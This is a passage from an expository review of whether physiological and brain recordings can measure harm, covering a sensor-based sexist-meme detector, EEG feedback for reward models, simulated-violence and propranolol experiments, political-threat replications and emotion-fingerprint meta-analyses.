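This kind of scaling preserves the order of each person's reactions, so it suits the claim that people rank events alike. It can't support the claim that they react with equal strength, because it gives everyone the same range. Applying it to each person's readings in Levenson's experiment would have erased the gap in strength between the American and Minangkabau volunteers. That would be a correction if the gap came only from one group having colder fingers, but if one group was more distressed, it would remove the difference that a harm measure is supposed to detect.

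The scaled number also depends on what else a person saw. Someone who sees only mild jokes will still have a "worst" joke, and it will get the same extreme score as a threat shown to somebody else.

### Sixteen viewers and 3,984 memes

The sexism detector built by Arcos and colleagues deals more directly with harm, but it learns to reproduce the judgements of people who wore no sensors for the experiment. The memes came from the 2025 edition of the EXIST contest, where six annotators had already labelled each one. The majority called 2,003 memes sexist and 1,367 not sexist, and the annotators reached no majority on the other 614. Agreement was only fair. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.282 on whether a meme was sexist and 0.103 on whether it belonged to the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence.

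The 16 viewers were eight men and eight women of different nationalities, in their 20s and 30s. Arcos and colleagues thought this age range especially relevant because earlier research had found younger people more tolerant of sexist content, and they wanted to see whether such viewers reacted unconsciously. The choice is reasonable for that question but odd for building a general detector, because a group chosen partly for its tolerance may react less than the people the memes are about.

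Eight of the viewers wore eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate watch. The other eight wore a 16-electrode EEG headset and the same kind of watch. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes and covered 100 to 170 memes, each shown until the viewer responded. Viewers also answered control questions to check that they had understood what they saw. At least two people viewed every meme. The two experiments produced 15,496 recordings, which works out to just under four per meme and nearly a thousand per viewer.

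People spent an average of 15.8 seconds on directly sexist memes and 13.7 seconds on non-sexist ones, and their eyes paused more often on the sexist memes. They spent longest, 17.6 seconds on average, on memes that portrayed or condemned sexism without endorsing it. A harm measure that treated longer looking as a sign of harm would rank these memes as more harmful than the directly sexist ones. Times varied widely, with standard deviations between 9 and 12 seconds.

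Arcos and colleagues interpret the longer looking as greater mental effort. But they did not match the memes for visual or textual complexity, and they acknowledge that complexity could affect the readings whether or not a meme is sexist. A crowded picture with a long caption takes longer to look at. Language also affects looking time, because about half the memes were in Spanish and half in English, and an international group won't read both equally easily. The researchers also found that the right pupil narrowed when viewers saw memes that objectified women. They connect this with aversion, but pupils also narrow when a picture is bright.

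Heart rate showed no significant effect. Arcos and colleagues suggest that brief, still images may not provoke a strong enough bodily reaction. This fits the film experiments, in which heart rate did not distinguish unpleasant clips from neutral ones, and it leaves gaze and brain activity as the main useful measurements.

To find out whether the recordings improved detection, the researchers compared programs by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen sexist meme a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sexist one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1. A program that used only the meme's content, including a description written by an AI model, reached 0.768. Adding EEG raised this to 0.783, and adding gaze and heart rate raised it to 0.794. In a thousand such pairs of memes, the full program would put about 26 more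 in the right order than the content-only program. Arcos and colleagues report this gain as statistically significant, though it is not much larger than the uncertainty of 0.016 to 0.019 that they give for the two scores.

The program improved most at spotting the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence, where its F1 score rose 26%, from 0.259 to 0.327. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged memes that belong in the category with the share of memes in the category that the program flags. Only 51 of the memes carried this label, so a handful of changed decisions could account for much of the rise.

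A more basic limit is that the program is trained to predict the annotators' majority vote. Suppose a viewer is badly shaken by a meme that five of the six annotators found harmless. Her reaction can only mislead the program, and Arcos and colleagues describe such divergence as a possible source of noise. Their experiment therefore tests whether a few people's bodily reactions help predict what most annotators think, not whether those reactions reveal harm that the annotators missed, even though that would be the best reason to record them.

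A higher AUC also does not show that the reactions transfer to other people. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested the program on each part in turn after training it on the rest. Each experiment had only eight viewers, so the reactions used in testing almost certainly came from people whose reactions to other memes had been used in training. A fairer test of transfer would leave out one viewer, train on the others and measure how much that viewer's recordings improved the predictions.

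The full meme program also needs someone to put on a headset before it can score a new meme, because it takes viewers' signals as an input. The simulated car could react to a scene no driver had ever seen, because its network predicted the reaction from a picture. Recording viewers for each meme might suit a research collection, but it would be impractical for a website that receives thousands of memes an hour.

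### What other teams found in the recordings

The 2026 contest let outsiders try the sensor data. According to EXIST 2026, 122 teams from 16 countries entered, and they could choose whether to use the recordings. Some of the best evidence on whether the signals are useful comes from a team that did not use them.

Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, first checked whether EEG differed between sexist and non-sexist memes. Each session had 80 measurements, covering five frequency bands at each of 16 electrodes. They condensed these into 21 combinations that kept about 95% of the variation. Across 15,477 sessions, the averages of these combinations did not differ significantly between the two kinds of meme (p = 0.61). If both kinds had the same effect on these measurements, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 61% of the time. The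 kind of meme accounted for roughly 0.1% of the variation. When the 80 measurements were tested separately, none differed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

The team did find a statistically significant difference between directly sexist memes and those that condemned sexism. But it accounted for only about half a percent of the variation, and with more than 10,000 sessions even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The team left the sensor data out of its system. On the leaderboards for predicting how annotators' votes would split, the system came first in sorting memes into types of sexism and fourth in the other two meme tasks.

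This is hard to reconcile with the results of Arcos and colleagues, who reported lower activity over the right front of the head for sexist memes and built a detector from EEG alone with an AUC of 0.717. Several things could explain the conflict. Fasulo and colleagues looked only for linear differences, which are shifts in the average of the measurements or of weighted sums of them. A more flexible program could use patterns that such a test misses, such as activity that is either unusually high or unusually low. Arcos and colleagues also used summary statistics of the raw signal along with the frequency bands. Some of these could reflect viewing time, since a longer recording has more chances to contain an extreme value. They also marked electrodes as significant at p < 0.05. If they didn't correct for multiple comparisons, about four of every 80 comparisons would pass that threshold on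 average even with random data.

Another possibility, which matters more for the calibration population, is that viewers may have reacted in opposite directions. If sexist memes raised a certain kind of brain activity in half the viewers and lowered it in the other half, the two shifts would cancel in a test that pools everyone, and the test would find nothing even though every viewer had reacted. This would be a problem for a designer who hoped to apply one standard to everybody, because the same reading would point to opposite conclusions in different people.

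Fasulo and colleagues did not test gaze, heart rate or any non-linear model, and they say that whether those signals are useful remains an open question. Their result is evidence against a simple, shared EEG signature of sexism in these data. It is much weaker evidence about the gaze recordings, where Arcos and colleagues found some of their clearest differences.

The two teams very probably analysed at least some of the same people. The training set has the same 3,984 memes, and EXIST 2026 describes the same glasses, watch and headset, the same 45-minute sessions and the same three-second pause between items. ECIR 2026's *CLEF tracks presentations* (2026), a programme from an information retrieval conference, lists the meme study's three authors among those who wrote the contest's own paper.

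Some details don't match, however. Arcos and colleagues report 7,714 recordings with EEG, about half of the 15,477 sessions in the contest analysis. The contest figure is within 20 of their total for both experiments, so the contest file may list every session, with or without EEG, or the organisers may have recorded more EEG. The contest page also describes sensors worn during annotation, whereas Arcos and colleagues' viewers looked at memes that others had already labelled. If the recordings do overlap, the second analysis uses data from the same few people, and agreement or disagreement between the teams isn't evidence of how a new group would react.

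Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, dropped the sensor data because the test set contained 64 EEG measurements that were missing from the training set. Their program used only the words on each meme and finished 40th of 118 entries at predicting how votes split on the maker's intention.

Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026) kept the sensors. They averaged each signal across everyone who had viewed an item and fed the result into a program along with the annotators' demographics, the text, the images and some yes-or-no answers from a language model. Averaging can hide opposite reactions. If one viewer's pulse rises by ten beats and another's falls by ten, the program receives a zero, the same as for two people who didn't react. The team compared many versions of its system, but the starting version already included the sensors and no comparison removed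 them alone, so their contribution is unknown. The language model's answers about stereotyping and objectification ranked among the most influential inputs. On whether a meme is sexist, the team's system scored 0.43, while Fasulo and colleagues' sensor-free system scored 0.54 on the same measure. The two systems differ in so many other ways that the gap can't be attributed to the sensors.

### Brain signals as feedback on error and preference

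Other researchers use bodily reactions to tell a machine how well it is doing. Their systems raise the same question of whether one person's reactions can stand in for another's, although they don't measure harm.

In the most encouraging example, described by McDuff and Kapoor, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2018) trained a program to draw sketches using the facial expressions of people who looked at its earlier attempts. The new sketches evoked significantly more positive expressions from a separate group, so one group's reactions did improve what another group saw. But it is easier to draw a sketch that makes most people smile than to judge a sexist joke, since some viewers may smile at the joke precisely because it demeans others.

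Brain recordings have given more mixed results. In a 2026 experiment, researchers combined EEG from 21 people with other information to try to predict preferences better. The combination did not beat existing reward models, which are programs that learn to predict which outputs people will prefer, usually from people's stated choices or ratings. The EEG may have held little information about preference, it may have repeated what the reward models already captured, or the useful patterns may have differed from person to person. The overall result can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does not support the idea that brain activity offers a better standard than asking people.

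In 2025, Julia Santaniello and colleagues tested more directly whether a program trained on some people works on others. They recorded 25 people with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. They trained programs to estimate from these recordings how well an artificial agent was performing a task. When they fine-tuned a program trained on other people, using a small amount of data from the person it would be used on, the average F1 score rose by 17% for distinguishing two levels of performance and by 41% for distinguishing more than two.

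Gains of that size suggest that a standard learned from other people misses a good deal about each new person, especially when it has to make finer distinctions. A device with one regular user can benefit from these gains, because that user can spend a few minutes calibrating it. But a harm measure is usually meant for people who will never wear the sensor, so it can't be fine-tuned on them.

The fNIRS researchers could fine-tune their programs because they knew independently how well the agent was performing, and could pair each recording with the right answer. To fine-tune a harm measure in the same way, even for a willing person, researchers would already need to know which events had harmed that person and which had not. They would have to ask, or investigate in some other way, before they could learn anything from the sensor.

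## Laboratory tests of whether the body tracks judgements of harm

Researchers can ask people wearing sensors what they consider harmful or wrong and compare the answers with the recordings. If the two don't match among the people measured, there is little reason to expect the recordings to reveal what anyone else considers harmful.

### Pretending to shoot a man

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, ran two experiments with 108 volunteers each. Their main measure was total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow of blood. It rises when small vessels narrow, and earlier research had linked such rises to negative stress. The formula is:

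resistance = 80 × mean arterial pressure / cardiac output

Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. A person with a mean pressure of 90 and an output of 5 litres has a resistance of 1,440.

In one experiment, volunteers simulated five violent actions. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer while a plastic pipe protected it, smashed a rubber hand that stood in for his with a rock, fired a replica handgun at his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a baby doll against a table. Before each action, the experimenter stressed that it was pretend and would hurt nobody. Volunteers held the object for a minute while they thought about what they were going to do, then acted, then sat quietly for another minute.

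A separate group watched someone else perform the same actions. The remaining volunteers made similar movements without a victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. Physical effort alone can change circulation, so Cushman and colleagues chose movements that took about as much energy as the pretend violence.

| Group | Average change in resistance before the action | Average change after the action |
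|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend harm | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

Resistance rose significantly more in the people who performed the pretend harm than in either of the other groups. The gap was already there in the first minute of waiting, before anyone had done anything, when resistance was up by about 90 in those who were going to perform the harm and by about 30 in everyone else.

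Volunteers who watched the violence reported about as much negative feeling as those who performed it, and both groups reported more than those given harmless tasks. Yet before each action, the resistance in the watchers' blood vessels had risen barely more than it had in people about to slice cardboard bread. Someone looking at a sexist meme is more like a watcher than a performer, so a harm measure based on blood vessels could easily miss that person's distress.

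### Reacting to an act known to be harmless

People may hate hurting others because they dread the victim's suffering (outcome aversion, in Cushman and colleagues' terms). They may also dread the action itself (action aversion). A child who hits other children and sees them cry may come to find hitting unpleasant even when nobody will get hurt. Since performers and watchers expected the same harmless outcome, outcome aversion would produce similar reactions in both groups. The performers' stronger reaction therefore supports action aversion.

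The evidence is good but not conclusive. Holding the gun may have led performers to imagine a real shooting more vividly than watchers did. Pointing a gun at a stranger's face on request is also socially awkward, and control tasks such as hammering an imaginary nail didn't account for that awkwardness.

If action aversion is real, the body responds partly to how an action looks and feels. Cushman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb might produce little aversion because the movements are ordinary. If harm were defined by the bodily reaction, the fake shooting could then count as harmful and the torture order as harmless.

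### Stress and the lifeboat

The other experiment compared people's stress reactions with their moral judgements. Volunteers counted backwards in sevens from a four-digit number while researchers recorded the change in resistance. The volunteers then imagined being on a sinking lifeboat and rated how acceptable it would be to throw one person overboard to save the rest. People whose resistance rose more during the arithmetic tended to find this less acceptable (r = −0.31).

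The correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. It comes from only 51 of the 108 volunteers, mostly because of poor signals and missing blood-pressure readings. With 51 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.04 and −0.54. When volunteers simply answered yes or no to whether pushing the person overboard was acceptable, their answers had no detectable relation to their stress reactions, which is a difficulty for a harm measure meant to give yes-or-no verdicts.

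The simulated-violence experiment gives the correlation some support. Its volunteers also judged five dilemmas, including whether to smother a crying baby to hide a family from enemy soldiers. Among the 71 people with usable data, those with stronger bodily reactions again tended to be less willing to harm one person to save several (r = −0.32). Performing pretend violence strengthened the bodily reaction, but the three groups gave similar answers on average, so it had no detectable effect on later moral judgements. The correlation may therefore reflect a lasting difference between people, such as a generally anxious temperament, rather than bodily reactions shaping their moral judgements.

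Refusing the sacrifice also differs from judging it harmful. Everyone on the lifeboat can agree that drowning harms the person thrown overboard but disagree about whether saving the others justifies it.

### Damping arousal with a drug

Giving people a drug that reduces arousal tests more directly whether arousal affects moral judgement. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues used propranolol, which blocks some of the receptors through which adrenaline and noradrenaline stimulate the heart.

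Their theory separates visceral arousal from affective appraisal, which psychologists often combine under "gut feelings". Visceral arousal is the body's state of activation. An affective appraisal is a judgement about the emotional quality of something, such as that it is disgusting. A person can call an act disgusting while their pulse stays steady. According to the theory, people condemn an act when it seems harmful and when it seems disgusting. Arousal contributes only indirectly, by giving disgust more weight when an act is so strange that people can't easily tell whether it harms anyone.

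In a double-blind trial, the researchers randomly gave 43 healthy young adults 40 milligrams of propranolol and 47 others an identical-looking placebo. An hour after the pill, a measure of heart contraction confirmed that propranolol had reduced sympathetic activity. About an hour later, participants read short descriptions of acts and rated how immoral, harmful and gross each act was, and whether it had a victim. The main analysis covered seven everyday acts, such as cheating in class and stealing from a neighbour, and three unusual ones: having sex with a corpse, rubbing faeces on a Bible and eating a dog after its natural death.

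Gray and colleagues found no direct effect of propranolol on how immoral people thought the acts were. For everyday acts, the estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.17). Perceived harm predicted condemnation with or without the drug. When two participants rated an act equally gross but one rated it one standard deviation more harmful, that participant typically rated it 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations more immoral.

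Disgust mattered most for the unusual acts, where the corresponding figure was 0.74 on placebo and 0.47 on propranolol. (The paper's text gives 0.20 for propranolol, but its table gives 0.47, which is roughly what the model's coefficients add up to.) For everyday acts, the figure was 0.20 on placebo and 0.29 on propranolol. This fits the theory, but the evidence that the drug weakened the role of disgust is fragile, because it just passes the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.048) and depends on three acts. The researchers had also chosen the sample size for a different study, about stress.

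The missing direct effect is a problem for the view that people detect wrongdoing through a racing heart. It is less of a problem for the view that arousal matters in intense situations, because reading the words "cheating in class" probably causes little bodily arousal. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that videos of wrongdoing might give a different result.

In an earlier trial, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people propranolol and 20 a placebo before presenting them with moral dilemmas. They expected the drug to make people more willing to inflict direct harm for the greater good, but it made them less willing. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a strong stress reaction causes people to refuse the lifeboat sacrifice. However, propranolol does not block the receptors that make blood vessels narrow, so neither trial directly tested the reaction that Cushman and colleagues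 measured.

### Moral disagreement in the brain

Brain recordings might contain information that measurements of the heart and blood vessels lack. In *Decoding Moral Judgement from Text*, Gherman and Zander (2024) tried to tell from EEG whether a reader agreed or disagreed with a moral statement. Their pilot study had three participants.

Each participant watched 16 news clips, each about a minute long, on immigration, racial discrimination, sexism or homosexuality. After each clip, they read ten statements that the researchers had written with help from ChatGPT but presented as comments from people online. The words appeared one at a time, and the last word determined the statement's moral position. For example, after a clip about the persecution of gay people in Uganda, one statement ended by saying that gay people deserve "freedom" and another said "prison". Participants pressed a button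 to show whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure. The researchers then tested whether a program could classify the brain's response to the final word.

The program could not reliably separate agreement from disagreement. Its accuracy averaged 50% when it used the period from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the word appeared, and 57% for the period from 400 to 1,000 milliseconds. One participant reached 65% in the longer period, which was better than chance. Earlier studies had found differences in the average brain response to acceptable and unacceptable statements, but a difference that is clear in an average of many responses can be too small to identify in a single one. One of those studies had predicted people's agreement from their recordings, but another attempt to classify single responses, using data from two of the earlier studies, had also performed at chance.

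The program did much better at separating morally charged words from neutral ones, with 77% to 78% accuracy. But the charged words ended the statements and called for a response, whereas neutral words such as "eventually" came earlier. The program may have learned to recognise the end of a sentence or a reader preparing to press a button.

Gherman and Zander suggest that brain signals could eventually replace or supplement explicit feedback in training language models. For their next study, they plan to recruit only people who strongly support immigration and homosexuality and strongly oppose racism and sexism. Strong views should produce clearer signals, so this is a sensible way to test whether decoding works at all, but it would be a poor way to choose the people whose reactions calibrate a system. A program that recognises disagreement in these participants might also recognise it in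 someone who supports Uganda's laws, but that person would disagree with "freedom" instead of "prison".

### Threat and politics: from 46 people to everyone

Research on politics and threat is an unusually clear example of what can happen when scientists test a finding from a small group on other people. *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits* (Oxley et al., 2008) reported that people who reacted more strongly to threats held different political views from people who reacted less.

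Researchers telephoned a random sample of residents of Lincoln, Nebraska, and recruited 46 people with strong political opinions. All but one described themselves as white and non-Hispanic. Participants gave their views on 18 issues, including military spending, immigration, the death penalty and gay marriage. The researchers scored these views by how far they favoured protecting the social group, as Americans of the time would have understood it. About two months later, the participants viewed 33 images while sensors recorded their skin conductance. Three images were threatening: a very large spider on a frightened person's face, a dazed person with a bloody face, and an open wound with maggots in it.

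Skin conductance rose more in people with above-average support for protective policies than in the other participants (p = 0.05). After adjustment for age, gender, income and education, a reaction one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.38 standard deviations more support. Reactions to pictures of a rabbit, a bowl of fruit and a happy child were not related to support. People with more protective views also blinked harder at sudden bursts of noise, although this relationship was significant only after the same adjustment.

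The study attracted wide attention. Twelve years later, in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) reported a replication with 202 people, which they had preregistered by recording their plan before collecting the data. In a post about the replication, Bakker's team explain that they recruited these people in Philadelphia, followed the original procedure as closely as they could and used the same threatening images, which they had requested from Oxley's team. They also ran looser replications with 352 people in the United States and 81 in the Netherlands. None of the replications supported the original conclusion, and further analyses also found no evidence that conservatives reacted more strongly.

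Sample size is one likely reason for the difference. To be statistically significant at the usual level, a simple correlation has to be at least 0.29 in a study of 46 people, but only 0.14 in a study of 202. If the true correlation were 0.1, the smaller study could detect it only if its estimate were at least 2.9 times the true value.

The measurements were another problem. In *The psychophysiology of political ideology*, Osmundsen, Hendry and colleagues ran two large replications in Denmark and the United States and reanalysed all the published studies. Kevin Smith, one of the original Nebraska researchers, was a co-author. The team found little support for the claim and serious problems with using skin conductance to measure sensitivity to threat. When skin conductance was reliable, it reflected bodily changes that accompany shifts of attention, which were unrelated to ideology. Bakker's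 team likewise found that reactions to different images did not form a single trait. If a person's reaction to a spider barely predicts their reaction to a wound, three pictures can't show how sensitive that person is to threats in general.

Some results still support a link between threat and conservatism. Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025), in *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, reviewed 19 studies and counted 11 in favour. But that count includes studies that used questionnaires, memory tests and brain scans, and it weights small and large studies equally. The reviewers also note that in the replications by Osmundsen and colleagues, stronger skin responses were associated with some conservative views among the Americans but not among the Danes. If that difference is real, a standard calibrated in one country would give misleading results in the other.

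*Being of one mind* (Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher, 2026) tested whether bodily reactions, combined with people's own reports, predict politics. The study had usable data from 71 people in the United States and 172 in the Netherlands. As expected, threatening images raised skin conductance more than neutral ones on average, but individual differences in that reaction did not predict conservatism in either country. Skin conductance was only weakly related to how aroused participants said they felt in the Netherlands, and there was no clear relationship in the United States.

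Self-reported arousal was weakly and positively related to social conservatism in the laboratory, but the relationship was statistically significant only in the American sample. Dolan (2024) reports in *Yet another study disputes link between conservatism and negativity bias* that the researchers repeated this part online with more than 1,000 people in each country and found no clear evidence of a link, so self-reports explained people's politics no better than skin measurements did.

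### From an average difference to a threshold

Controlled experiments can find average effects and, within a particular task, their causes. Gray and colleagues used random assignment to separate the effect of propranolol from other differences between people. The control tasks in the simulated-violence experiment make it unlikely that effort alone caused the performers' blood vessels to narrow. A harm measure needs a threshold that sorts individual readings correctly, which is more difficult to establish than an average effect.

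The simulated-violence data show how much these two aims can differ. Before the action, resistance rose by an average of 75 for pretend violence and 29 for harmless tasks, but the standard deviations were 73 and 83. If the readings followed a bell curve, a threshold halfway between the averages, at 52, would catch about 62% of the readings taken before pretend violence and wrongly flag about 39% of those taken before harmless tasks. To catch 90% of the violent cases, a designer would have to lower the threshold to −19, which is below the resting level, and would then wrongly flag about 72% of the harmless cases.

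These error rates apply to the volunteers whose readings set the threshold. In a group that reacted in the same way but half as strongly, the threshold of 52 would catch only about 35% of the violent cases. The designer could not learn this from the original volunteers' recordings, because it depends on how strongly other people react.

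## Bodily recordings compared across emotions and cultures

A threshold set on one group would transfer more easily to other people if each emotion had its own bodily pattern. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies. Basic emotion theory predicts that these patterns exist, which the paper calls the "fingerprint hypothesis". Constructed emotion theory predicts that episodes of the same emotion vary widely, because the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. The paper calls this the "population hypothesis". For example, someone who shouts in anger needs more oxygen than someone who sits and fumes. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who developed constructed emotion theory, is one of the paper's senior authors.

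### Average changes from rest

Siegel and colleagues searched English-language articles published from 1950 to 2013. They kept experiments that induced an emotion in adults from non-clinical samples, for instance with films, mental imagery or harassment, and that also recorded the same people at rest. These experiments had 8,443 participants and supplied 739 results for anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and deliberately neutral tasks. (The abstract counts 202 studies and the main text 204, and a few other totals also differ slightly.)

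To compare pulses with blood pressures, the researchers converted every result into a standardised change:

d = (average during the emotion − average at rest) / standard deviation

Suppose resting pulses average 70 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and the average rises to 75.2 during anger. Then d is 0.52. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 70% of the angry readings will be above the resting average, compared with half of the resting readings.

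Larger studies counted for more in the pooled averages. Many studies had also taken several measurements from the same people, which are not independent evidence, so the researchers used a model that separates the sources of variation:

observed result = overall average + deviation of the study + deviation of the measurement within the study + sampling error

These are the pooled values of d for four common measures. A dash means that fewer than four results were available.

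| Emotion | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Skin conductance responses | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Neutral task | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

Skin conductance responses, which are brief rises in skin conductance, increased by similar amounts in all five emotions. The averages for disgust and happiness are almost identical, so this measure would not separate a viewer disgusted by a meme from one delighted by it. The paper prints the same estimate and confidence interval for anger, based on 14 results, as for sadness, based on four, so one of the two may be a copying error. *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion* (Winton, Putnam and Krauss, 1984)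 found something similar within a single group of people who were shown 25 emotional slides. Skin conductance responded most to the slides that viewers rated very pleasant or very unpleasant.

Heart rate separates some emotions on average. It rose in anger but hardly changed in disgust, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.39 to 0.66 for anger and −0.15 to 0.28 for disgust) do not overlap. However, a steady heart rate doesn't identify disgust, because heart rate also changed little during neutral tasks. A harm measure based on heart rate would tend to miss people who find a meme disgusting. Systolic blood pressure has the opposite problem, since it rose nearly as much during neutral tasks as in happiness.

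Siegel and colleagues concluded that none of the average changes was specific to one emotion.

### Variation within one emotion

The averages conceal a lot of disagreement. In an experiment that Hess and colleagues published in 1992, heart rate rose strongly during anger, while in one that Frazer and colleagues published in 2002 it fell. Some disagreement is inevitable because every study samples a limited number of people, so the researchers estimated how much was left over. For heart rate in fear they had 37 results. A statistic called Q, which adds up the weighted squared distances of the results from their average, should be about 36 if the results differ only through sampling error. It was 210.81. The share of variation that sampling error doesn't explain, known as I², is then:

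I² = (210.81 − 36) / 210.81 ≈ 83%

The researchers had at least four results for 35 combinations of measure and emotion. The average differed significantly from rest in 22 of them, but I² was 30% or more in 16.

Basic emotion theorists often attribute such variation to differences in method. Siegel and colleagues tested several, including whether the experimenters used films or imagery and whether other people were present, and found that they explained almost none of the variation. The type of volunteer made more difference. In studies of fear, heart rate barely changed among students (an estimate of −0.06) but rose among people from the wider community (0.83). Systolic blood pressure in anger rose most in studies of women only. These comparisons are between separate studies, so the students may have had less frightening experiences. If the difference is real, a threshold set on students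 would be too low for everyone else and would flag too many of their reactions. Even so, the type of volunteer and the mix of men and women together explained only about 4% of the variation in the fear results, and no detectable share for the other emotions.

The true average changes may also be smaller than those in the table, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. When the researchers assumed severe bias of this kind, the overall estimate fell by 26% for fear and by 53% for sadness.

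### Combining the measures

Emotions that look alike on each measure separately could still differ in their pattern across measures, so Siegel and colleagues trained a program to identify the emotion from several measures at once. Each case was a study's set of average changes rather than one person's readings. Most studies had recorded only a few measures, so more than half of the values were missing. The researchers filled them in with the kind of algorithm that film services use to predict ratings.

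The program identified 76 of 241 cases correctly, or 31.5%. Random guessing among the six categories would score about 17%, but labelling every case as anger would score 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger. The program labelled 89 cases as anger and was wrong on 43 of them, including 11 cases of happiness. It recognised only four of the 37 cases of fear.

So much data was missing that the program could easily have failed to detect a real pattern, so its result is fairly weak evidence that no pattern exists. Two earlier experiments are more informative. Stephens and colleagues in 2010 and Kragel and LaBar in 2013 used the same music and films, and each team found a combination of measures that distinguished emotions among its own participants. According to Siegel and colleagues, the two combinations did not match. A harm measure could likewise work well for the people it was calibrated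 on and then fail for another group.

Siegel and colleagues argue that even successful classification would not reveal a fingerprint. A pattern that identifies anger statistically need not occur in any angry person, just as no actual family had 3.13 members, the average for middle-class American families in 2014. The point about averages is correct, but it makes the population hypothesis hard to refute, because both success and failure at classification are compatible with the hypothesis. A designer doesn't need to settle this, because a pattern that reliably identified anger in new people would be useful whether or not it counted as a fingerprint.

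### The case for distinct patterns

Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, reviewed 134 publications and reached a more favourable conclusion, finding considerable specificity once emotions are divided into subtypes. As Siegel and colleagues describe her proposal, heart rate rises in an activated form of sadness and in disgust at contamination, but falls in a deactivated form of sadness and in disgust at mutilated bodies. If she is right, the average of 0.07 for disgust could hide two consistent reactions in opposite directions.

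Kreibig also argues that the nervous system is capable of such precision. In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Walter Cannon thought that the sympathetic branch acted all at once, which would have left little room for different patterns. Later research found separate pathways to each organ, with little or no crossover. The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler argues that emotions should prepare the body differently, even before the person moves, because they have different goals. In 2004 he pooled studies of fear and anger and found considerable differences between them. Siegel and colleagues did not, although more than half of their data came from those two emotions.

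Researchers who think each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern explain results like these in several ways. Robert Levenson, a psychologist who has recorded bodily reactions for decades, suggests that looking at pictures in a laboratory may be too mild to produce the pattern of a real emotion. Stemmler wants researchers to examine many measures together. Kreibig criticises earlier pooled analyses for leaving out breathing. Siegel and colleagues included it, but with only five results for anger and six for fear, so her objection still partly applies.

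The mildness objection is harder to assess. Siegel and colleagues rated how rigorously each study induced its emotion, and the ratings did not explain the variation. But nobody has an independent test of whether an emotion occurred, and most studies asked the participants. A defender of the fingerprint hypothesis can therefore reply that people in the studies that contradict it were not really angry or afraid. That may be true, but the same reply could be made to almost any contrary result.

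A more obvious weakness of Kreibig's method is that she reported the typical direction of change for each emotion without weighting the studies by size, so a study of 10 people could count as much as a study of 100. Siegel and colleagues also note that she did not measure how much the studies disagreed. Her review is good evidence that researchers have repeatedly found differences between emotions, but weaker evidence about how large or dependable those differences are.

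Both papers cite William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist who held that emotional feelings are perceptions of bodily changes. Siegel and colleagues quote his remark that "Fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear". Kreibig quotes his claim that different people's fears keep "enough functional resemblance" to share a name.

Even if Kreibig is right about subtypes, they make a harm measure harder to build. If heart rate rises in one kind of disgust and falls in another, the program needs information about what the viewer was looking at to interpret the pulse. That may be easy to provide for a picture of a wound, but a sexist meme would require a judgement about what the meme means, which the recording was supposed to help make.

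### The Minangkabau of West Sumatra

Siegel and colleagues did not compare cultures, and few researchers have done so with recordings of the autonomic nervous system. The best-known cross-cultural comparison grew out of *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions*, in which Ekman, Levenson and Friesen (1983) recorded 16 people while they posed emotional faces or relived emotional memories. Heart rate rose most in anger and did not rise in disgust. According to the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, heart rate and finger temperature differed most between emotions in posed-face experiments of this kind. Many physiological measures distinguish negative emotions from one another better than they distinguish positive ones, according to the same chapter.

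Levenson, Ekman and colleagues then gave the posed-face task to the Minangkabau, a Muslim farming people who trace descent through the mother and strongly discourage public displays of negative emotion. *Emotion and autonomic nervous system activity in the Minangkabau of west Sumatra* (1992) compared 46 Minangkabau men with 62 Americans. The two groups showed similar patterns of bodily changes, but the Americans' changes were larger on average.

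The Minangkabau had the same kinds of bodily changes as the Americans but did not report the same emotions, according to *Presents evidence delineating just how much nature shapes our emotional* (2012), a popular article on an anonymous blog. The blog article is a poor source for such an important finding, and it gives no figures for the size of the difference.

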